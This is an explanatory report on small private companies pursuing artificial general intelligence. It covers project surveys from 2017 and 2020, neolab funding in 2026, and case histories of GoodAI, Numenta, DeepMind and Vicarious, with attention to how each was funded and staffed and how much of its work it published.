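# Small companies pursuing artificial general intelligence: how they are funded, staffed and made public

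## What a small AGI company is and how many there have been

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, rather than perform one kind of task. A few very large developers account for most of the money spent on it today. Since the 2000s, however, small private companies have also tried to build it, at first with a few million dollars and now often with a billion or more before they have anything to sell. Each has had to decide whose money to take, whom to hire, how to keep them, and how much of its work to make public, and their choices have varied widely. Some gave away their code, while others have published almost nothing.

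### The terms

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, used Deep Blue as an example of AI that is not general. The computer could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. They added that a system could work across many domains and still be fairly crude, though most people who speak of AGI presume that it would be highly capable. Superintelligence is a stronger term, meaning AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence. Benaich (2026), in *State of AI Report 2026*, noted the term's recent appearance in a White House executive order, but the order uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026.

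Developers now mostly pursue these aims by training large neural networks. This takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, and labs spend much of their money on it. Training produces the model weights, the numbers a model learns, which are a large part of what a lab gets for that money. The weights can be copied to a disk and taken elsewhere, and whoever has them can run and modify the model.

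"Small AGI company" has no standard meaning. In this report it means a private company that says it aims to build general AI, had at most a few hundred staff in the period described, and was not owned by a large technology company. DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, qualifies only until the sale. Microsoft's in-house AI research group does not qualify at any point. Non-profits do not qualify either, though several are useful comparisons.

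The definition relies on a company's stated aim because outsiders can seldom check anything else, but such claims are easy to make. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little or no such work in public. Some may have been working in private. The researchers suggested that others may have wanted the attention that the label brings.

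"Small" here refers to headcount, and a lab with few staff can have a great deal of capital. Discovery Loop, a start-up led by the computer scientist Jeff Dean, is an extreme case. *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company had a founding team of 43 and announced a seed round (its first main sale of shares to outside investors) of $1.2 billion on December 2, 2026, or about $28 million per person. Such labs need more money than salaries alone would require partly because of compute, which typically makes up well over half of their spending, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that specialises in AI.

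The press and investors use the word "neolab" for a researcher-led AI lab founded since about 2024, usually with funding before it has a product. The financial site 24/7 Wall St., in *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (January 2026), described the idea as largely gathering some of the world's top experts in a field and building a company on their ability to train models. The site was sceptical because a rival with enough academics of its own could aim at the same market. Neolabs and small AGI companies only partly overlap, since not every neolab pursues general intelligence and many small AGI companies are older than the word.

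### Who pays, and what outsiders get to see

Small AGI companies have six main sources of money, and one company may draw on several. A rich founder can pay for the work personally for as long as their fortune and interest last. Donors give mostly to non-profits and expect a public benefit instead of a financial return. Venture investors buy shares, usually over several rounds beginning with the seed round and the Series A, and count on a later sale or stock-market listing to get their money back. Chip makers and cloud companies also invest, often alongside agreements to supply the computing capacity the lab needs. State funds provide public money for scientific, economic or strategic reasons, such as wanting a capable developer in their own country. Customers pay for a product or contract work, which spares the company from selling more shares but draws its staff towards whatever sells.

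Companies differ in how much of their work they disclose. A paper describes a method and its results, so other researchers can judge the idea and try to repeat it. Code lets them run the method, and weights let them run and alter the trained model without paying to train it. If a company releases only a product, outsiders can test how the system behaves but cannot inspect how it works. If it releases nothing, they have only its announcements to go on. These forms of disclosure are not always cumulative, because a company can publish weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release) and still withhold the training data, the code and any proper account of the method.

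### Two attempts at a full list

Most earlier surveys of AGI research compared the technical designs of selected projects. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to find every active project and record the facts that would matter to a regulator. Seth Baum directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to humanity as a whole. Baum reported searching eleven technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings and two online lists, and running keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar. The search found 45 projects in 30 countries.

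Three years later Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey for the same institute. They also used Crunchbase, a database of start-ups; GitHub, where programmers share code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted a project as active if it had put out any visible update in the previous three years, even a blog post, so a group that disbanded in 2019 could still appear in the list for 2020. They found 72 projects in 37 countries.

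The number of projects hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, although the published counts rose by 60 percent, from 45 to 72. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 list, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum's search had missed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues added those 24, and one more that had since stopped, to the original 45, which gave a corrected figure of 70 for 2017. By 2020, 13 of those 70 had become inactive and 15 new projects had begun.

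Both surveys recorded seven attributes of each project: institution type, whether it published its code, military connections, nationality, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded the older data under their own rules, so readers can compare what Baum found in 2017, what the wider search would have found for that year, and what existed in 2020.

| | 2017, first search | 2017, wider search | 2020 |
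|---|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| In private corporations, at least partly | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions, at least partly | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Some AGI code openly online | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Countries with a presence | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| Stated goal of benefiting humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Active on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
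| Small or small-to-medium in size | 25 | 49 | 53 |

Private corporations' share of the list rose from 24 percent in the first search to 46 percent in the corrected figures for the same year, and then to 54 percent in 2020. Most of the apparent shift from universities to companies therefore came from searching in different places. A search of journals and conferences misses many start-ups because they often don't publish there, and 14 of the 29 private companies new to the list turned up only through Crunchbase. Some of the shift was real. Academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mainly because their leaders retired or moved on to other work.

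About half of the 2020 projects published code. Of these projects, 33 had some online and five more offered it on request, while the survey found none for the other 34. Any AGI-related code counted, yet only 14 of the 39 projects in private corporations had published some, compared with 11 of the 15 in academic institutions. Secrecy was thus already common among AGI companies in 2020, well before a lab could raise a billion dollars without a product.

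Most projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some of those looked like one person's hobby. Another 23 had roughly five to 15. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, which were included because the surveys counted a simulated brain as a form of AGI. Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up, came next, with 30 to 50. Discovery Loop's founding team of 43 would have made it one of the larger AGI projects in 2020.

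Eighteen projects had dedicated AGI safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, four dismissed it, and the remaining 38 had no public position that could be found. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Three corporate projects, including GoodAI and Vicarious, explicitly rejected profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues took these statements at face value and warned that the real number of profit-seekers was probably higher.

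### What the surveys could not see

Both surveys relied on openly published information, and the later one searched mainly in English, so its 72 projects are a lower bound. Part of the undercount can be estimated, because six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence then and could be dated only after their websites went up. Some may have been in "stealth mode", deliberately keeping their work quiet, and others may just have been slow to put up a page. Fitzgerald and colleagues reasoned that about six more such projects might exist unseen in 2020. If so, the like-for-like counts are 70 projects in 2017 and about 78 in 2020, which would be modest growth.

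The bias in the count matters as much as the shortfall. Companies that publish nothing may be missed altogether, so every figure on openness or safety overrepresents those that publish papers and code, which are easier to find and describe. A blank entry under safety may mean that a company neglected safety or that it worked on safety privately.

Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that did only deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless their developers said outright that they were trying to build AGI. This exclusion affected the result more than any gap in the search. Deep learning was already the dominant method in AI, so there were too many such projects to examine one by one, and they would have far outnumbered the others. The rule was sensible for a survey of declared AGI projects, but it means that the list doesn't include everyone whose work might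 lead to general AI.

### The neolabs of 2026

In *The Rise of NeoLabs*, published in June 2026, Kotite and Rosenberg (2026), partners at the investment firm Radical Ventures, counted more than 40 neolabs that had together raised more than $40 billion since 2024. They attributed $15 billion of that to labs pursuing general intelligence. These labs include both teams that had left the largest developers and companies building "world models", which learn to predict the next state of an environment, whereas language models predict the next word.

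Radical Ventures compared these sums with two others. The frontier labs, the small companies' largest competitors, make some of the world's most capable models and had taken in nearly $400 billion. The $15 billion is less than 4 percent of that. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, while the neolabs raised about seven times as much, or some $37 billion, in a single year. Nearly all of the $40 billion must therefore have arrived in the twelve months before the count.

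Radical Ventures has a financial interest in some of the companies it describes as neolabs. Its report ends with a list of 15 model developers it has invested in, including World Labs, Decart and Inherent, all three of which the report also gives as examples of neolabs, and it invites founders of other neolabs to get in touch. The firm later co-led Discovery Loop's seed round. This interest probably does little to distort the figures for individual funding rounds, which companies tend to announce. It could more easily affect which companies the firm counts as neolabs, because its definition leaves plenty of room for judgement. It defines a neolab as a start-up "focused on long-term technical breakthroughs" and "typically" founded by researchers from leading companies or universities.

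The difference between the surveys' 72 projects and Radical Ventures' 40-odd neolabs does not show that the field has shrunk, because the two counts cover different things. The institute's surveys counted projects of every institutional kind, which could include a lone programmer with a GitHub page and a declared aim of building AGI. Radical Ventures counts start-ups, most of them with eminent founders and a great deal of money. Its total would include a well-funded neolab that works only on biology, which the surveys would have left out. The surveys also gave no total for funding, so they offer no earlier figure to compare with the $40 billion. The closest available count of small AGI companies in 2020 is the 39 projects in private corporations. For 2026, it is whichever of the 40-odd neolabs account for the $15 billion, plus older or poorer companies that investors do not track.

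The institute does not seem to have repeated its survey since 2020, and the newer counts are narrower or weaker. In May 2026, Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* listed twelve AI labs that were each valued at more than a billion dollars but had no product or revenue. Funding rounds had valued them at nearly $130 billion in total, and together they had raised over $29 billion. That is more than the $15 billion that Radical Ventures reported for general intelligence a few weeks later, so the two counts must differ in what they include.

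Automated counts vary even more. Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026), a web scan up to September 2, 2026, lists 90 independent labs founded since the start of 2022, 25 of them in 2024, the peak year. The scan found only one supporting page for 44 of the 90. When asked a similar question that also covered funding, the same service found 27 labs founded since 2021 that had raised about $54.66 billion, 77 percent of it by five labs (*27 AI labs founded since 2021 raised about $54.66B*, 2026). Both scans ran to the same day, so the threefold difference shows how much the count depends on the wording of the question.

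## GoodAI and Numenta, paid for by their founders

GoodAI, in Prague, and Numenta, in California, both appear in the institute's surveys. Each began with money that a founder had made in another business, so neither had to persuade a venture investor before starting work on general intelligence. GoodAI changed its technical approach several times and tried to enlist outsiders in the research, while Numenta kept to one theory of the brain for two decades.

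### A game studio's earnings

Marek Rosa, a Slovak programmer, founded the game studio Keen Software House. Its best-known game, *Space Engineers*, sold more than a million copies within a year, as Weber reported in *Space Engineers dev launches AI spinoff*. GoodAI began inside the studio in January 2014 as a research project. Rosa put $10 million into it, announced it as a company in July 2015 and ran both businesses as chief executive. The company hoped to achieve artificial general intelligence in as little as ten years, according to Radio Prague's *GoodAI’s Marek Rosa Part 1*.

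A company's runway is how long its money will last at its current rate of spending. GoodAI's runway depended almost entirely on staff costs. The estimates here assume that each employee cost between $60,000 and $100,000 a year, including pay, taxes, office space and computers. This range did not come from GoodAI. A team of 20 would spend $1.2 million to $2 million a year, so $10 million would last between five and about eight years. A team of 30 would spend $1.8 million to $3 million a year, so the same $10 million would last roughly three to five and a half years.

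In *GoodAI One Year Later* (2016), Rosa wrote that he had continuously added to his original $10 million and was prepared to put in more, so that the company would always have at least $10 million in reserve. On the assumptions above, that reserve would fund a team of 30 for at least three years. The original investment came to about $333,000 per person for a team of that size, compared with the roughly $28 million per person that Discovery Loop announced in 2026.

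GoodAI had 30 researchers in August 2016. By the following March it had 20, according to Danaylov (2017), in *GoodAI CEO Marek Rosa on the General AI Challenge*, and GoodAI gave the same figure in 2018. It also had a consulting arm from 2016. Rosa said he started it because companies wanted his researchers' expertise. It promised clients "exclusive and preferential access" to the core team and its results, which was awkward because GoodAI was about to publish its research plans and ask outsiders to help with them.

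### A roadmap of skills

GoodAI began with Brain Simulator, a free visual tool that let outside developers assemble and test artificial brain designs. Within a year of the launch, Rosa had shifted most of the effort to planning. The plan appeared in November 2016 as a roadmap listing the skills a general AI would need and a paper explaining the thinking behind it.

In that paper, *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Rosa and Feyereisl treated intelligence as a way of searching for solutions to problems. For them, a skill is anything that narrows the search or directs it better. The most valuable skill is therefore the ability to acquire more skills and build on them, which they called gradual learning. Their example is a newborn who has to get to the airport. The child will almost certainly never get there by trying actions at random, but a child who has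 already learned to crawl, walk and open doors has a reasonable chance. A teacher shortens the search further by choosing what the child learns next.

The roadmap divided skills into those programmers would build in and those the system would learn. It had five stages. At stage 0 nobody has written any code, and at stage 1 the system has only its built-in abilities. At stage 2 a teacher corrects it directly while it learns simple general skills and begins to learn language. By stage 3 the teacher can instruct it in words, and it can explore usefully by itself. Stage 4 is human-level AI, which keeps improving itself.

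Researchers began work on each skill with a task that the system ought to be able to do. If it failed, they had a research problem, which they could solve by changing the system's design, so that it had the skill or could learn it, or by changing the sequence of lessons. The new skill then became the starting point for later ones. This rule reopened some problems that other researchers considered solved. For example, a program that played excellent chess counted as a solution only if it had reached that level by building on simpler skills.

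In 2016 GoodAI had four groups doing this work. The Brain group designed networks that could grow and reuse what they had learned, and the School group wrote the lessons and maintained the roadmap. Software engineers built Arnold Simulator, the successor to Brain Simulator, and a fourth group worked on safety and the long-term future. Rosa intended to divide the roadmap's open problems between these groups and academics, students and hobbyists outside the company. In *GoodAI Framework + R&D Roadmap Now Available for Public Review* (2016), he said that publishing the framework and roadmap was meant to increase transparency and cooperation, and asked readers for comments.

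Rosa and Feyereisl saw that the problems on their roadmap were hard to hand out, because each depended on everything the system had already learned, whereas anyone can work on an ordinary open problem by itself. An outsider might need GoodAI's current AI system to make any progress, and even then the answer might not fit with anyone else's. Publishing the roadmap was therefore not enough to let others carry it out, and the company's next efforts to attract collaborators ran into much the same trouble.

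### An institute and a $5 million prize fund

GoodAI first sought to collaborate with other groups through the AI Roadmap Institute, which was meant to collect different groups' plans for general AI, translate them into common terms and show where they agreed. As a sample of this work, Rosa and Feyereisl compared two environments for teaching a general AI step by step in *Consolidating the Search for General AI*: GoodAI's own School for AI, and CommAI-env. School for AI placed a system in a simple visual world, whereas CommAI-env gave it only messages from a teacher. They suspected that using only language would make it harder to judge which tasks were difficult, though they also considered the two environments complementary. The comparison is sensible, but it is only about a page long and one of the two environments is GoodAI's own.

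GoodAI launched the more ambitious General AI Challenge in February 2017. Rosa (2017) said that the company had allocated $5 million in prize money for several years of rounds, and he hoped that general AI would arrive before the money ran out. Rosa's *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge* (2017) describes the contest as a way to crowdsource the search for general AI and make it more diverse.

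The first round, which Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues described in *General AI Challenge Round One* (2017), was about gradual learning. Contestants had to supply an agent, a program that acts on its own, and connect it to an environment called CommAI-env. The agent exchanged raw bytes with the environment and received a signal indicating how well it was doing. The judges cared more about how quickly the agent learned new tasks than about how well it performed tasks it knew.

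More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 entries arrived, and no agent completed all the test tasks. In *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* (2017), Rosa announced that the jury had chosen no winner and had divided $7,000 among four finalists for their ideas. The finalists were a former NASA astronaut with a robotics company, a Microsoft engineer in Denmark, a physicist in Vienna and a computer scientist in Japan. The engineer had worked on his entry for more than 150 hours in his spare time, so he earned less than $12 an hour if the finalists shared the money equally.

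Entrants in the second round, in 2018, proposed ways to avoid a race to build AI in which developers neglect safety or a few people keep the benefits. The round drew 59 entries, more than four times as many as the first, presumably because entrants only had to write an essay, not build a working agent. The judges scored entries on likely impact, feasibility, acceptability to the parties involved, ethics and novelty. Six entries shared $15,000, as Rosa reported in *Solving the AI Race finalists* (2018).

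GoodAI's *Round results* lists the winning entries. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified proposed global solutions to the AI safety problem, and Ehrik Aldana applied a theory of international coordination to AI development. Among the runners-up, Gordon Worley proposed self-regulation by developers, while Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a professional guild for AI engineers. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust answer. GoodAI invited the authors to discuss their ideas at a conference it was helping to organise in Prague, and one of the judges invited them to submit papers to a special issue of a journal. The contest gave some little-known writers an audience, but there is no sign that it changed how any developer behaved. GoodAI was in an odd position to judge it, since the company's stated mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible".

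The two rounds paid out $22,000 in total, less than half of one percent of the $5 million. Rosa had planned to continue the first round in 2018 and hold others later, but GoodAI's results page covers only these two. The company also supported the Animal-AI Olympics, in which university researchers tested AI agents on tasks from studies of animal intelligence. Even a large contribution to that would leave most of the $5 million unaccounted for. The most likely reason is that the prizes depended on success. Rosa and Feyereisl had originally proposed paying millions of dollars to whoever built an agent that learned gradually, and nobody built one.

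### Grants for Badger

In December 2019 GoodAI published *BADGER*, which describes a new agent design called Badger. A Badger agent consists of many small "experts" that pass messages to one another. All the experts follow the same rules, but each has its own internal state, much as the cells of a body share their DNA but do different jobs.

Training happens in two loops. The outer loop, which resembles evolution, changes the rules the experts share. In the inner loop, which resembles one animal's lifetime, the rules stay fixed and the experts can change only their states and what they communicate. GoodAI wanted the outer loop to find rules that would let the agent learn through communication among its experts, so that it could master an unfamiliar task without further changes to the rules. This kept the earlier aim of learning how to learn, but replaced a long list of skills with a single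 mechanism that researchers could study in small experiments.

With Badger, GoodAI could also fund outside research on more specific questions. In October 2020 it made the first award from a $300,000 fund, giving $24,000 to a group led by Tomáš Mikolov at the Czech Technical University in Prague. Mikolov had led the development of word2vec, a widely used method of representing words as lists of numbers, and had worked at Google and Facebook. CTU (2020) explained that the group would study agents rewarded for finding new places in a virtual maze or for behaving differently from other agents. The researchers wanted to know which features of an agent and its surroundings produce new behaviour, because a system that seeks novelty may keep learning where other rewards are rare.

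The fund soon exceeded its first limit. VentureBeat reported, probably in 2021, that GoodAI had awarded more than $650,000 to nine projects, all of it from Rosa. The recipients included Deepak Pathak of Carnegie Mellon University, who studied how curiosity drives learning, and Ferran Alet, a doctoral student at MIT who worked on models that adapt to new tasks from little data. GoodAI's spokesman said the company made sure that intellectual property from the projects was shared, though not necessarily with everyone, because each agreement protected both sides' interests.

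The grants paid out about 30 times as much as the prizes. They also suited the work better, because a grant pays for a researcher's time whatever the result and lets the company choose the question. Prizes reward finished answers, and GoodAI's problems were hard to solve without its own system and vocabulary.

Rosa gave a plainer reason in *Marek Rosa*, an interview with the Prague AI network prg.ai from about 2022. GoodAI could not hire everyone it wanted, because many of them were committed to academic careers. He said Badger had given the staff and their collaborators a common language but had not yet produced practical results. The harshest criticism he had heard was that GoodAI had not shown Badger to be more efficient than the alternatives. He said it could help to test whether an agent becomes more capable as it gains experts. More than two years after the design came out, experiments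 to show this were planned but had still not been run.

### From general AI to games and drones

By the time of that interview, GoodAI was moving towards things people could use. It was part of an EU-funded robotics project and was making a game in which players trained characters. It had recently rebuilt the game around pretrained language models, so that players could tell a character what to do, and persuade or threaten one that refused. The company also wrote software to give such agents a long-term memory, and a benchmark to measure how well they kept learning. The game, *AI People*, reached players, but GoodAI withdrew it in April 2025 for an indefinite period of further development, according to the company's blog.

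Drones have since become GoodAI's most visible project. Rosa's *Prometheus* (2025) describes a drone of the same name that four engineers built in four months. It flies indoors without a pilot or satellite navigation. A language model reads a text description of what the drone sees and chooses commands such as "take off" or "move to this point", and separate software on the drone carries them out. In the 2025 prototype the language model ran in the cloud, so the drone needed a connection. The company aimed to fit the model on board and have groups of drones work together.

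Rosa spun the project out in November 2025 as GoodAI Swarm Robotics. GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype in June 2026 and looked for fire brigades, builders and industrial inspectors to try it. It plans to sell its own drones and license the software to other manufacturers.

GoodAI is still active in 2026, though mostly on applications. Its research page still quotes Rosa's lifelong dream of general AI. In November 2025, his biography gave that dream as his reason for founding the company and listed his projects at the time as a second *Space Engineers*, its underlying software, *AI People* and autonomous agents. GoodAI had not produced a general AI when the ten years mentioned at its launch ended in 2025. The studio that paid for it is doing well enough to keep releasing games. In *Marek’s Dev Diary* (2026), Rosa counted three major free updates to the original *Space Engineers* that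 year and promised another for its successor.

### Numenta's single theory

Jeff Hawkins made his money in handheld computers. He co-founded Palm, which made the PalmPilot organiser, and then Handspring, which made early smartphones. In 2002 he set up a non-profit institute to study the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles perception, language and planning. In 2005 he founded Numenta with Donna Dubinsky, who had run both hardware companies, and the researcher Dileep George. Hawkins and Dubinsky provided much of Numenta's funding.

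GoodAI had begun with a list of abilities and was willing to use any mechanism that produced them, while Numenta began with a particular mechanism, the one used by the neocortex. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, Hawkins argued that the neocortex constantly predicts what it will sense next, and that all its regions do this in much the same way. If so, researchers who worked out the common method could build it into machines. Numenta therefore tried to keep its models consistent with what biologists knew about real neurons, a restriction most AI developers did not adopt.

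Numenta's researchers published their theory in scientific journals as it developed. In *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2016), Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad proposed that a neuron uses most of its connections to recognise signs that it will soon have to fire. These signs prepare the neuron to fire but don't trigger it, and a network of such neurons can learn sequences and predict the next item. Later papers applied similar ideas to cortical columns, small repeated units of the neocortex. In this account, each column learns its own models of whole objects as the eyes or fingers move over them, and the columns then vote on what the object is. Hawkins called this the Thousand Brains Theory and explained it for general readers in *A Thousand Brains* (2021).

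In 2013 Numenta released its main software under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use and change a program but requires those who distribute a changed version to publish their code on the same terms. Academics and hobbyists could use the software for free, and companies that disliked the condition could buy a commercial licence instead. Numenta's patents on its methods gave companies another reason to buy one. Numenta also tried several products, including Grok, which looked for unusual patterns in data from computer servers, and later a system for running language models cheaply on ordinary processors.

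In 2024 Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project, with support from the Gates Foundation, to build a working system based on the theory. The project released its software, called Monty, under a licence with very few conditions, and Numenta pledged not to enforce the relevant patents against people who used the ideas. In 2025 the project became a separate non-profit. Its researchers have tested Monty on recognising simulated household objects and judging their orientation, and report that it learns them with far less computation than conventional deep networks. This is useful evidence for the theory, but a general AI would have to do much more than recognise objects.

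### What the money could and could not buy

Their founders' money gave both companies time for basic research. Rosa told AI Business' *Marek Rosa and GoodAI* (2016) that he could afford such research without having to release a product within a year or two. In the prg.ai interview he said he had wanted to pursue general AI from the start, even if the company was completely stuck for its first five years. A venture investor who needs to sell within a decade would find that hard to accept. Hawkins could likewise spend years studying the biology of neurons without knowing whether it would lead to a better machine.

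The drawback of such patience is that nobody outside the company can insist on a result. Badger's central claim was testable, at least on a small scale, and with Rosa's money GoodAI could have afforded to test it early. A lack of money therefore does not fully explain why GoodAI had so little to show for the design by 2022. Either the work was harder than expected or the idea was weaker, and the published record does not show which.

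Rosa said he needed people with experience in a few narrow specialities, but there were not many of them in Prague. He said they would be hard to attract even to a branch in Montreal, because most already had established careers. He could pay for part of their time through grants but could not make GoodAI their main employer. He also could not have paid to develop the leading language models. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $5.3 billion before ChatGPT came out, 530 times Rosa's first investment. GoodAI and Numenta had both hoped that a better design would make such spending unnecessary. By about 2022 GoodAI was building on ready-made language models instead, and Numenta was soon selling software to run them.

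Both founders have since sought outside funding. The Thousand Brains Project accepted a grant from a donor, and Rosa's advertisement for a chief executive of the drone company listed raising a seed round among the duties.

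## DeepMind and Vicarious, venture-funded and later sold

DeepMind, in London, and Vicarious, in the San Francisco area, both started in 2010 to build general AI and relied on venture investors instead of a founder's fortune. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, backed both. Both ended up inside Alphabet, Google's parent company, but DeepMind stayed independent for little more than three years and Vicarious for about twelve.

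### An investor who already believed in general AI

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy and video game designer before he earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand whom he met there, and Mustafa Suleyman, a friend since his school days. They had no product or revenue, and almost every investor they approached turned them down, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an angel investor's blog. Hassabis later recalled that finding the first money was "very hard".

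He therefore sought out Thiel, who funded the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there. His talk in August 2010 was the first public mention of DeepMind, but he mainly wanted a minute with Thiel. He had prepared a remark about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. At a party in Thiel's house, according to Business Insider, he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but different strengths. Thiel met the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

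Hodson put Thiel's contribution at roughly the same sum, £1.4 million of the £2 million raised. That total must cover only the first round. Re/code, a technology news site, reported at the time of the sale that DeepMind had raised more than $50 million and had about 50 employees, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence startup DeepMind for $500 million*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company.

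By the time of the sale, Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, held 27 percent of the shares. Hassabis had 21 percent, Suleyman 5 percent and Legg 4.5 percent, according to figures Pulse took from the British company register. The three founders together held less than a third of the shares, so they probably could not have decided the company's future without their investors.

### Academics in an attic

DeepMind's first office was the attic of a terraced house in Bloomsbury, across the road from University College London. Many of its recruits came from Europe, where, Hodson suggested, the Silicon Valley giants were paying less attention. Legg had written his doctorate at a Swiss AI laboratory, and others from the laboratory joined him at DeepMind, as the laboratory's university, USI, noted with some pride in *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014).

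Hassabis wanted the company to combine a university's talent with a start-up's drive. Researchers gave up some of an academic's freedom to choose topics and worked on a programme that he set, but they escaped the usual pressures of academic life. Past and present employees told Hodson that the programme was one of DeepMind's main strengths. The programme drew on neuroscience, but more loosely than Numenta's did. Hassabis thought copying the brain's wiring was like trying to understand Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He preferred to borrow the brain's general methods, such as replaying past experiences to learn from them.

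Outsiders saw very little of this work. DeepMind's website mentioned "powerful general-purpose learning algorithms" and first applications in simulations, e-commerce and games, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014) reproduced a Re/code passage that called the company "secretive". DeepMind had no commercial product that anyone could test.

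### The Atari paper

In December 2013 seven DeepMind researchers published a result that others could judge. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu et al., 2013) described a program that learned to play 1970s and 1980s video games from the picture on the screen. Two of the seven, David Silver and Ioannis Antonoglou, have since founded their own labs.

The program used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards, here the changes in the game's score. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it estimated a value *Q(s, a)*, the total future reward it could expect if it took that action and played as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. If the estimates are right, they satisfy this equation on average:

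*Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)*

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, *a′* ranges over the actions available there, and *γ* is the discount on later rewards. Training repeatedly adjusted the estimates to shrink the gap between the two sides.

There are too many possible screens to store a separate value for each, so a neural network estimated the values. It took in the last four frames, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one estimate per possible action. Earlier attempts to combine neural networks with this kind of learning had often been unstable, partly because successive frames are very similar. Mnih and colleagues stored the latest million frames of experience and trained the network on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. The agent also chose some moves at random so that it kept discovering new possibilities.

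DeepMind's researchers tried seven games with the same network design and training settings, and gave the program no information about the rules. It beat all earlier learning programs on six games and an expert human player on three. It was still a long way from general intelligence, partly because it had to learn each game separately. But one method had learned several quite different tasks without anyone redesigning it, which was the sort of evidence DeepMind needed for its stated aim.

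News of the sale to Google broke on January 26, 2014, 38 days after the paper's date. The paper cannot have started the bidding, because Hassabis had been negotiating with Google for much of 2013 and talks with Facebook had already failed. The bidders may well have seen the work privately, since *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014) reports that Google bought the company shortly after DeepMind demonstrated the software. Everyone else could read the paper to learn about what Google had bought. One report of the sale, quoted on the blog Afflictor, noted that DeepMind had no commercial products but cited the paper as a sign of its progress.

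### The sale and the ethics board

Google confirmed the purchase of DeepMind but not the price. Re/code reported $400 million, other outlets about $500 million, and Hodson later gave $600 million. *Google's Intelligence Designer* put it at £400 million, then worth $650 million. Some of the difference may come from payments that staff would receive only if they stayed. On these figures, the price was between eight and thirteen times the $50 million that DeepMind had reportedly raised. Hodson reported that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000 percent return.

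Google's cash and computing power attracted Hassabis, who hoped to use them without losing control of the research. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from Hodson's sources, many of them anonymous, because Hassabis declined to be interviewed for the article. DeepMind was to remain a separate entity, and Hassabis had always insisted that it stay in London. USI cited analysts in the *Financial Times* who said Google's terms were better than Facebook's.

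The founders also asked for an ethics board. The public learned of it through a leak, reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) on the day the deal became known. Popular Science, in *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*, described the board as a condition of the sale and acknowledged that it had no idea what the board would do. Five years later, a person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be developed. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

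That was a strong power on paper, but it applied only to a technology that did not yet exist, and outsiders could not check whether the board was ready to use it. Three years after the sale, DeepMind still refused to say who the members were or whether they had ever met, according to a press report that the Oxford Martin School reproduced. The founders later sought firmer protection through a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, but the talks failed in 2021, according to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021). Hassabis told staff that an ethics board composed mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had therefore won considerable freedom in their daily research but no lasting independence. Hodson judged in 2019 that Google had so far interfered little, though some researchers were already complaining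 about the layers of approval needed to submit a paper. Google DeepMind's publication rules have since become stricter.

### Vicarious announces a result without a paper

Dileep George, who had co-founded Numenta, started Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who had spent time at Thiel's Founders Fund. In 2012 the company raised $15 million in a round led by Good Ventures, the investment firm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Vicarious's board. Vicarious was a "flexible-purpose corporation", a Californian legal form that lets a company put a social goal ahead of profit. Phoenix told Scientific American that he did not expect Vicarious to demonstrate full AI before 2028 (*Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI*).

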